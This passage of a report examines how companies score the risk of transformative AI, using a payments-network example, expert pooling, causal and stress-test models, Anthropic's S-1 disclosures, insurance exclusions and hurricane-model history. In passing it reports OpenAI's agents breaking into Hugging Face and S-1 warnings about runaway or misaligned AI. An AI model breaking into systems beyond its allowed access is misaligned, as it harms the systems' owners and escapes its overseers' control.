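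If each expert has separate evidence, neither mean is correct. The company should then multiply the strengths of the experts' evidence, and the result depends on what the experts believed before they saw it. Suppose all three started at 0.1%. The low expert's evidence changed nothing, the middle expert's multiplied the odds by about 10, and the high expert's multiplied them by about 111. Together they multiply the odds by about 1,100, which gives a probability of 53%, far higher than any expert's estimate. If all three had started at 10%, the same estimates would combine to 0.009%. Experts on AI read many of the same papers and test results, so a company should rarely treat their evidence as separate. Tammet and colleagues tested their rules on simulated cases with two sources, so a company still has to decide which case its experts resemble.

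*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the arithmetic mean. One of its arguments is that the geometric averages for separate events need not add up to the geometric average for the events combined. Suppose the payments company splits its entry into attacks and accidents, and the experts divide their estimates like this.

| | Attack | Accident | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
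| Low expert | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Middle expert | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| High expert | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.17% | 0.53% | 3.7% |
| Geometric mean | 0.36% | 0.36% | 1% |

The two geometric means add up to 0.71%, so the company would have cut its expected loss from $5 million to about $3.6 million just by writing two entries instead of one.

A reader of the post offered a lottery as a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and the tenth person says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which makes the tickets look like a bargain. The payments company could be making the same mistake, since 90% of its $18.5 million comes from the high expert. That would be a good reason to find out why this expert says 10%. Other readers noted that medians and averages of log odds have been more accurate than plain averages on the forecasting site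 Metaculus. That evidence is useful for questions that have been settled, but it may not apply to a disaster that has never happened.

Arithmetic pooling has another advantage when the experts give ranges instead of single figures. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters (2025)*, a review of methods for clinical trials, notes that geometric pooling can put most of the weight between experts whose ranges barely overlap. Without the middle expert, geometric pooling might put most of the weight near 1%, a figure neither remaining expert believes. Arithmetic pooling would keep one peak near 0.1% and another near 10%, so the board could see the disagreement.

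Real surveys show gaps of a similar size. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

Earthquake specialists had this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when two research organisations estimated the hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, report that the two studies had broadly similar medians for a given site, but one had much wider uncertainty and therefore a significantly higher mean. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, then helped pay for a committee that wrote rules for collecting expert judgements.

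Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared 30 studies and found that following the rules had little effect on how much uncertainty a study reported, although the studies that didn't follow them varied more. One specialist had suggested multiplying the median from a doubtful study by the ratio of mean to median in better ones. For the payments company that ratio is 3.7, but there are no better studies of AI-driven network failures to check it against.

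### One year or five

The company signs five-year contracts with its network providers, so it might reasonably want a five-year score. If the yearly chances stay the same and the years are independent, the three estimates become about 0.5%, 4.9% and 41%. The scores are then 5, 10 and 20, and only the high expert's score has changed. Fraud still scores 10 because it was already in the top likelihood band, even though its expected cost over five years is $9 million.

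The pooling rule made no difference to the one-year score, but it changes the five-year score. The arithmetic mean of the five-year chances is 15.5%, which gives a score of 15, while the geometric mean is just under 5%, which gives a score of 10.

The risk manager could also average the experts' annual estimates first and then extend the resulting 3.7% over five years, which gives 17.2%. But if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, 15.5% is the better figure, because each year without a failure is some evidence for the lowest estimate. If the company starts by trusting all three experts equally, it should lower its average from 3.7% to 3.5% after one year without a failure, and to 2% after ten. This evidence is weak, so the company can't expect to learn from experience which expert is right before the contracts run out.

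Professionals can leave the time horizon unclear. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system and gave the mildest of its three versions a 3.32% chance of happening within five years, but also called it a "1 in 30-year" event. A 3.32% chance over five years is about 0.67% a year, or once in 150 years, whereas an event that happens once in 30 years has an almost 16% chance of happening within five. On the payments company's one-year scale, the first description would score 5 and the second 10. Claims Journal (2023) reported both descriptions to its insurance-trade readers without choosing between them.

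### Building the figure from steps

The company could instead estimate the chance with a causal model. Suppose attackers make four serious attempts a year on software that several payment networks share.

| Step | Chance today | If AI doubles each step |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers get in | 50% | 100% |
| The failure spreads to the main networks | 10% | 20% |
| The outage lasts long enough to ruin the company | 5% | 10% |
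| All three, with four attempts a year | About 1% | About 8% |

The expected loss rises from $5 million to $40 million, and the score from 10 to 15. Three doublings multiply the risk by eight, even though each looks like a moderate assumption. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, the chance would be nearly 15%, so a company that adjusts only one factor may well underestimate the total.

Banks could also use AI to restore their systems faster. If the chance at the last step then halved instead of doubling, the result would be 2% and the expected loss $10 million. The model doesn't help in choosing between 2% and 8%, but it shows that the disagreement is about how long an outage would last.

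Rounding also changes the score. The exact figure for today is 0.996%, which is below 1%, so an analyst who didn't round would give the failure a score of 5 instead of 10.

The company should also make sure everyone has the same attack in mind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different mechanism, so the combined figure describes no coherent scenario. One expert might put the chance of getting in at 50% because criminals often steal passwords, while another puts the chance of the last step at 5% while thinking of sabotage by a foreign government. The second estimate might not apply to criminals, since those who want a ransom might be easier to get rid of than saboteurs.

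### If it happened tomorrow

A stress test produces a loss of $500 million whichever expert is right. The company then has to work out which reserves or alternatives would let it survive the loss.

Suppose an outage costs a payments company $25 million a day in refunds, penalties and lost fees, and the company runs out of capital after 20 days. With another $100 million of capital, it would last 24 days. If it instead had a contract with a backup network that could carry half its payments from the fourth day, it would last 37 days, because it would lose $75 million in the first three days and $12.5 million a day after that. In a 20-day outage, the contract would reduce its loss from $500 million to $287.5 million.

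The backup would have to run on different software from the main networks, or the same failure could stop both. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, told financial firms in August 2026 to prepare for simultaneous disruption from shared technology. Offline payments are seldom an adequate fallback. In the survey Tronco describes, 92% of central banks said that offline payments were unavailable in their country or came only in limited or proprietary forms. After a ransomware attack on the processor BridgePay in February, some American shops and local governments could take only cash.

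Suppose the backup contract costs $4 million a year and saves $212.5 million in a 20-day outage. On expected loss alone, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of such an outage is above about 1.9%. By that test, the company should buy it if it uses the arithmetic mean of 3.7% but not if it uses the geometric mean of 1%, even though both means gave the same score of 10. A board that cares about the company's survival as well as average losses might buy the backup even at 1%, much as households insure their homes.

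The board also needs to distinguish the stress loss from the expected loss. Lloyd's estimates that the attack in its payments scenario would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion if it happened, but puts the expected loss at $140 billion. Anyone who mistook the expected loss for the size of the disaster would underestimate it by a factor of 25.

### Which choices mattered most?

| Method | Result | Assumption that drives it | Decision it supports |
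|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, one year | 5, 10 or 15 | Which expert to believe, and where the bands begin | Whether the board should discuss the risk |
| Matrix, five years | 5, 10 or 20 | The yearly chance stays the same | Whether to accept a five-year contract |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.7%, or $18.5 million a year | One expert is right, and nobody knows which | Buy the backup |
| Geometric mean | 1%, or $5 million a year | The experts are reporting on the same evidence | Don't buy it on cost alone |
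| Causal model | 1% today ($5 million), 8% if AI doubles each step ($40 million) | How much AI helps attackers and defenders | Which step to defend first |
| Stress test | $500 million | How long the outage lasts | How much capital to hold, and which backup to arrange |

The choice of expert changed the expected loss by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of 8 for the assumption about AI's effect on each step and 3.7 for the choice of mean. Going from one year to five multiplied the probabilities by between four and five, but changed only one of the three scores. Treating the experts' evidence as separate would have had a larger effect than any of these, giving answers from 0.009% to 53%.

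Similar gaps occur outside AI. Around 2000, seven teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant, using the same documents. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that for one accident, a break in the arm that connects a truck to the plant, the highest estimated frequency was 14,000 times the lowest. Some of the differences had mundane causes. For one pipe, teams included anywhere from 10 to 1,000 metres in their calculations.

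The six teams that used probabilities still largely agreed about which accidents were more likely. All six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely. The seventh team counted safety barriers without considering how strong they were, and ranked the same rupture among the most likely. The agreement among the six gives some support to companies that use rough probabilities only for ranking. It gives less support to the payments company, because its experts disagree even about whether the network failure ranks above routine fraud.

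Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the scenario's definition and the analysts' assumptions were probably the largest source of uncertainty, and that a risk assessment should report them clearly. The payments company's entry could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI-driven attack or fault stops the networks that carry most of our payments for at least 20 days |
| Owner | Chief operating officer |
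| Loss if it happens | $500 million, all our capital, at $25 million a day |
| Harm to others | Not estimated; customers and shops would lose money too |
| Chance in one year | 0.1% to 10% (three experts); arithmetic mean 3.7%, median 1% |
| Chance in five years | 0.5% to 41%, if the yearly chance stays the same |
| Score | 5 to 15 over one year, 5 to 20 over five |
| Expected loss in one year | $0.5 million to $50 million |
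| Why the experts differ | The high expert thinks AI will find flaws in shared software faster than suppliers can fix them; the low expert thinks banks would restore service within days |
| Other assumptions | Four serious attempts a year; no insurance payment; no government rescue |
| Response | Backup network on separate software, $4 million a year; worth buying on expected loss alone above 1.9% a year |
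| Trigger | An outage of more than 24 hours at any provider we share with competitors: repeat the stress test within a week |
| Next review | In six months, or when a new AI model makes any step in the causal model much easier |

The entry is longer than most boards would like. The company could show its board only the event, the two losses, the range of scores and the response, but the risk manager needs the rest. If the next review finds eight serious attempts a year instead of four, whoever updates the entry can roughly double the causal estimate without asking the three experts to start again.

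## Why has no method been widely accepted?

A risk manager would have trouble finding another company's version of the payments company's entry. Large companies do report AI as a risk, some at great length, but they publish rankings and warnings and hardly any estimates.

### What executives rank

*Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities* (2026), by NC State University's ERM Initiative and the consultancy Protiviti, is one of the larger regular surveys of corporate risk. In an online questionnaire in September and October 2025, 1,540 board members and executives rated 28 risks for the next two to three years from 1 ("no impact at all") to 5 ("extensive impact"). Cyber threats came first with an average of 3.39. AI came sixth, so its average was no higher than the fifth risk's 3.05.

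The respondents' main worries about AI concerned their own use of it. *The 3 Categories of AI Risk*, from NC State University's ERM Initiative, groups these worries as cybersecurity and data, integration with existing systems, and staff who lack the right skills. All three apply to the insurer's claims agent. The landlord's empty offices don't fit any of them, although they might fall under "customers and competition", which 42% of respondents chose as a top challenge for the next decade.

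The ranking measures only impact, which is one of the two columns a risk score needs. An average near 3 also hides any disagreement among the respondents.

In the annual poll by the large insurer Allianz (2026), AI rose from tenth to second among business risks. The NC State and Allianz results came out within about two months of each other, and a board could cite whichever one matched the level of concern it wanted to show. Neither ranking includes a probability that AI will transform the economy.

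### What companies tell investors

American public companies must describe their material risks in an annual report called Form 10-K, but the rules don't require them to give probabilities. The Conference Board's *AI risks disclosure 2025* (2025) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% by August 2025. By December it was 83%, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*. The most common concern in the August figures was reputational damage, which 38% of companies mentioned, while 20% mentioned cybersecurity (Carrier Management, 2025).

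*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers a wider range of companies and finds a lower figure, with 43% describing AI as a material risk. Legal and competitive risks are the most common. The wording often seemed vague or hypothetical, but the study did not systematically measure how much of it was boilerplate. Many technology companies blame harm to society on other people's misuse of AI and seldom mention their own part in building it.

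Companies disclose AI risks partly to avoid lawsuits, so a nearly sevenfold rise in disclosure within two years doesn't show that the risk rose as much. Investors can sue a company over a risk it failed to mention, but they have little reason to complain if it mentions a risk that never materialises. A company's lawyers will also want a paragraph about AI once most of its competitors have one.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) treats a sentence in such paragraphs as boilerplate if it would fit equally well in any other company's report. "AI poses risks to our business that we continue to monitor" fails this test. The paper rates a statement as "moderate" if it names a particular risk but no concrete response. The landlord would pass easily if it wrote that a 14% fall in rent would breach its loan terms and that it was repaying debt to prevent this. But that would also tell its tenants and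 competitors exactly how fragile it was, which may be one reason companies prefer vague statements.

### Extinction in a prospectus

Anthropic had more reason than most companies to be specific. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit before it first sells shares to the American public. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the section on risk factors runs to 69,800 words. Meta's had 15,600. But the section for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400, so word count is a poor guide to how dangerous a company is.

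Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also explains, as a risk manager would, how the danger could affect the company. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning that a serious accident with any developer's AI could hurt Anthropic by bringing public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did not cause it. An analyst could turn that warning into a stress test by assuming, for example, six months without a new release.

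The warnings that reporters have quoted contain no probabilities. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has personally estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. The company rates the misalignment risk from its current models as "low". These statements are compatible, because the first concerns all future AI and the second concerns a few existing models, but a customer who read both would still not know what to write in a risk register.

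Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic disclosed too much or too little about risk in its IPO filing. Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays the danger "quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it has little about the risks to people other than investors, and wanted a second prospectus for the public. The form's purpose explains part of this. An S-1 is meant to tell shareholders how they might lose their money, and the most they can lose is their whole investment, whether the company goes bankrupt or the world ends.

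### A price instead of a score

Insurance premiums could provide a number without this argument. If an insurer charges $20,000 a year for a policy that pays $1 million or nothing, it presumably puts the annual chance of a payout below 2%, since the premium also has to cover its expenses and profit. A company could enter that upper limit in its likelihood column.

However, insurers have been moving to exclude many AI risks instead of pricing them. In 2025, W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some of its liability policies, which would remove coverage for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. That November, the Financial Times reported that Berkley, Great American and AIG had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released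 optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

Insurers had learned to fear "silent cover", where a policy neither includes nor excludes a new danger. In 2017 the NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Some victims claimed on ordinary property policies that nobody had priced for cyberattacks, and a few of the disputes lasted for years. An AI exclusion prevents the same problem with AI claims. An insurer may exclude a risk because it has no idea how likely it is, so the exclusion doesn't show that the insurer considers a claim likely.

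Some insurers do sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, together with underwriters at Lloyd's, launched a policy for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% when the insurer assessed it to 85% later, the policy could pay for the resulting claims, but it would not pay if the accuracy had always been 85%. The premium reflects the chance that a particular tool gets worse, which the insurer can measure. Such a policy would suit the insurer with the claims agent, but it wouldn't pay the landlord if the tenants left.

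Developers have a different problem, which is that they may not be able to buy enough insurance. In *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, Zeballos-Roig reports that Anthropic says its present cover may be insufficient for AI incidents, and that a catastrophic one may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the filing also mentions that insurers may lack expertise. Anthropic's insurance has already fallen short on an ordinary legal risk. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that it didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that some of the company's promises to compensate others have no upper limit.

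### What correlation does to a premium

An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 companies a policy that pays $1 million if their AI fails, and each company's AI has a 1% chance of failing in a year.

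| | Failures are independent | One fault hits every customer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims in a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a very bad year | About $130 million | $10 billion |
| Expected claims per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost per policy of holding $10 billion ready, at 8% a year | Not needed | $80,000 |

In the second case, the insurer would have to charge about $90,000, or 9% of the payout, for an event with a 1% chance. A company that copied the premium into its risk register as a likelihood would overstate the risk ninefold. So even if insurers priced AI catastrophes, the price would reflect the shortage of capital as well as the risk. Hurricane premiums have the same problem, but the buyer can consult the storm model to separate the two.

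### How hurricanes got a number

Hurricane models were not popular at first either. In 1987, Karen Clark founded the first company to sell them. The software uses historical records to simulate thousands of years of storms, calculates the wind at each insured building, and estimates the damage based on how similar buildings have fared. Most insurers preferred to average their own recent losses, which were low because few hurricanes had hit Florida in the previous few decades.

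In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew hit Florida. Within hours, Clark's company estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, a figure many in the industry thought absurd. The total came to about $15.5 billion, and several insurers went bankrupt. Reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and credit rating agencies then began asking for model results. In 1995 Florida created a commission to judge hurricane models against published standards, and insurers could use the accepted models to justify their prices to the state.

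Models of cyber losses are perhaps halfway to wide acceptance. Insurers have plenty of data on ordinary breaches, and in 2021 seven large ones set up a company, CyberAcuView, to pool some of it. Catastrophic attacks are too rare to provide much evidence, and commercial models still disagree substantially about how large losses would be in a very bad year. Insurers use the models anyway, because they have sold the policies and must decide how much capital to hold. They also limit how much they depend on the models' estimates. Since 2023, for example, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states.

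| Condition | Hurricanes | Cyberattacks | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated losses | About 300 US landfalls since 1851 | Many small losses, very few huge ones | Failures of single systems, but no catastrophe and no transformed economy |
| Pooled data | Insurers' claims, matched to buildings | Partly, among some large insurers | Public lists of incidents, mostly without costs |
| A buyer who needs the number | Reinsurers, rating agencies, insurers that set prices in Florida | Insurers and reinsurers | Nobody who insists on a probability |
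| An authority that fixes the scale | Florida's commission | Lloyd's sets disaster scenarios for its own market | None |

The cyber column suggests that getting a model into use depends more on having a buyer than on having good data. The hurricane column suggests the same, since the storm records and the software existed before Andrew but few insurers wanted them. If so, the first very large AI loss might create demand for numbers within months.

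A first AI catastrophe would not produce the numbers needed for risk scores. After Hurricane Andrew, modellers had records of 140 years of earlier storms, and the next storm would follow the same physics. After an AI catastrophe, they would have only one case, involving a model that its developer had probably already replaced.

### Estimates that nobody can mark

The payments company would need far longer than its five-year contracts to find out which expert was right. Even if it considered only the 1% and 10% estimates and initially trusted them equally, it would need about 32 years without a failure for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the 1% estimate. By then, a chief risk officer who had adopted the wrong expert's method and anyone who had argued against it would have retired.

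The assessments also go out of date long before anyone can check them. The Delphi experts finished their last round in November 2025, but the results didn't appear until June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Florida's commission can review a hurricane model every two years because the atmosphere changes slowly. An AI commission on the same schedule would be judging assessments of models that hardly anyone still used.

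Short-term forecasts would be easier to check, so a method could earn some trust by predicting next year's fraud losses or the number of incidents that developers report. But, as with the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on near-term questions may be little help in judging who is right about distant ones.

### What specialists consider unsettled

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the unresolved problems at each stage of the risk management process. It sorts them into those where scientists disagree, those where AI doesn't fit established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it well. Wisakanto, Murray and Papadatos, who built the banded scale and the probabilistic models, co-wrote the paper. So the people with the most developed methods accept that the field is unsettled, although they may not each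 agree with every part of the paper.

One problem is how to tie the amount of acceptable risk to actual harm. In other industries, an official body does this. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must generally reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers therefore don't have to set these limits themselves. For AI, NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, and developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a proxy for risk.

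Another problem is the choice of baseline. Many developers assess marginal risk, the extra risk a new model adds to what already exists, but they measure it against different baselines, such as human performance, a rival's model or their own previous model. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect. If each new model is 5% riskier than the last, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher. A company's residual risk is meant to be an absolute level, which marginal assessments don't provide.

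They are also cautious about the methods for deciding what to do. Cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is deep or harms have no price. Robust decision making, which the landlord used to choose between repaying debt and buying another building, is largely untested for frontier AI.

Even if these problems were fully solved, a company would still have to convert estimates of risk to the public into estimates of its own losses. Ziosi and colleagues focus on harm to people and society, and they deliberately leave out risk transfer, such as insurance, because it doesn't reduce that harm.

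### Who would own the number?

Several executives in a company could plausibly own the subject of transformative AI, and each can reasonably regard it as mainly somebody else's. The technology chief understands the systems, the lawyers handle the disclosures, the finance chief controls the reserves, and the head of strategy is expected to think about the next ten years. Andrew Jones of The Conference Board says that many companies have recognised AI as a material risk but are still working out who oversees it and how problems reach the board. In the same research, 51% of S&P 500 companies disclosed technology skills among their directors, but under 3% disclosed AI expertise. Some directors surely know more about AI than their official biographies show, but a board with no AI specialist will find it hard to judge whether a confident estimate is a good one.

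Peter Slattery, who worked on both the Delphi study and the open problems paper, says that many organisations still treat AI risk as a compliance matter or a distant concern (interview in Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). A compliance department needs evidence that the company followed a process. Existing standards already provide that, so the department has no particular use for a better probability estimate.

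### The people who know and the people who pay

The Delphi study points to a similar mismatch across the whole economy. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable each was to a risk and how responsible it was for dealing with it. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but were rated at most moderately responsible. Developers of general-purpose AI were rated moderately to highly vulnerable (3 or 4) and scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies were rated just as responsible.

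The developer has the test results but limited reason to pay for an exact estimate of other people's losses. The landlord, who has good reason to want that estimate, has no access to the tests. Hurricane insurers were in a better position because they held the claims data and risked bankruptcy themselves.

The ratings support only limited conclusions because "responsible" combined three things: who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm. An expert could give a developer a 5 for any of them. A gap between responsibility and vulnerability is also normal. As Saeri and colleagues point out, passengers are more vulnerable to a plane crash than the manufacturer is, yet aviation has good risk figures. Regulators can demand evidence from manufacturers, and courts can make them pay. The gap is an obstacle for AI mainly because those mechanisms are new or missing.

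### The case against agreeing

The lack of a standard method may be partly beneficial. A standard written in 2023 would probably have relied on benchmarks that AI has since solved, and companies might have kept using it because their auditors expected it. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies may also game official categories by trying to have a system classified as low-risk to reduce their regulatory burden. They consider some disagreements about AI risk productive.

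When many firms use the same method, they can also all make the same mistake. Before 2008, banks around the world relied on credit ratings that underestimated the chance of US house prices falling nationwide. When prices fell, the banks all discovered the error at once. Banks that used the NGFS's retracted climate damage figures also shared an error, though with milder effects. In 2011, a new version of the software from RMS, a leading hurricane modeller, sharply raised many insurers' estimated losses without any change in the weather.

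If 100 landlords each misjudge the reserves they need by about 50%, some too high and some too low, their combined reserves will typically be wrong by only about 5%. If all 100 use a method that sets reserves 50% too low, their combined reserves will be 50% too low, and their banks will discover the shortfalls in the same year.

That argument holds only if companies without a common method would make different mistakes. The record on AI gives little reason to expect this. Superforecasters, specialists and AI researchers all underestimated how fast AI would improve, even though they had no common method.

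Companies could also use the same scale without agreeing on an estimate. Florida's commission accepts several competing hurricane models, and an insurer can compare their results because they all estimate the same kind of loss over the same period. A similar system for AI would specify the event, the time horizon and whose losses count, and leave competing modellers to estimate the probabilities. But someone would have to set it up and fund it, as Florida did after insurers had tried to leave the state and homeowners could not find cover.
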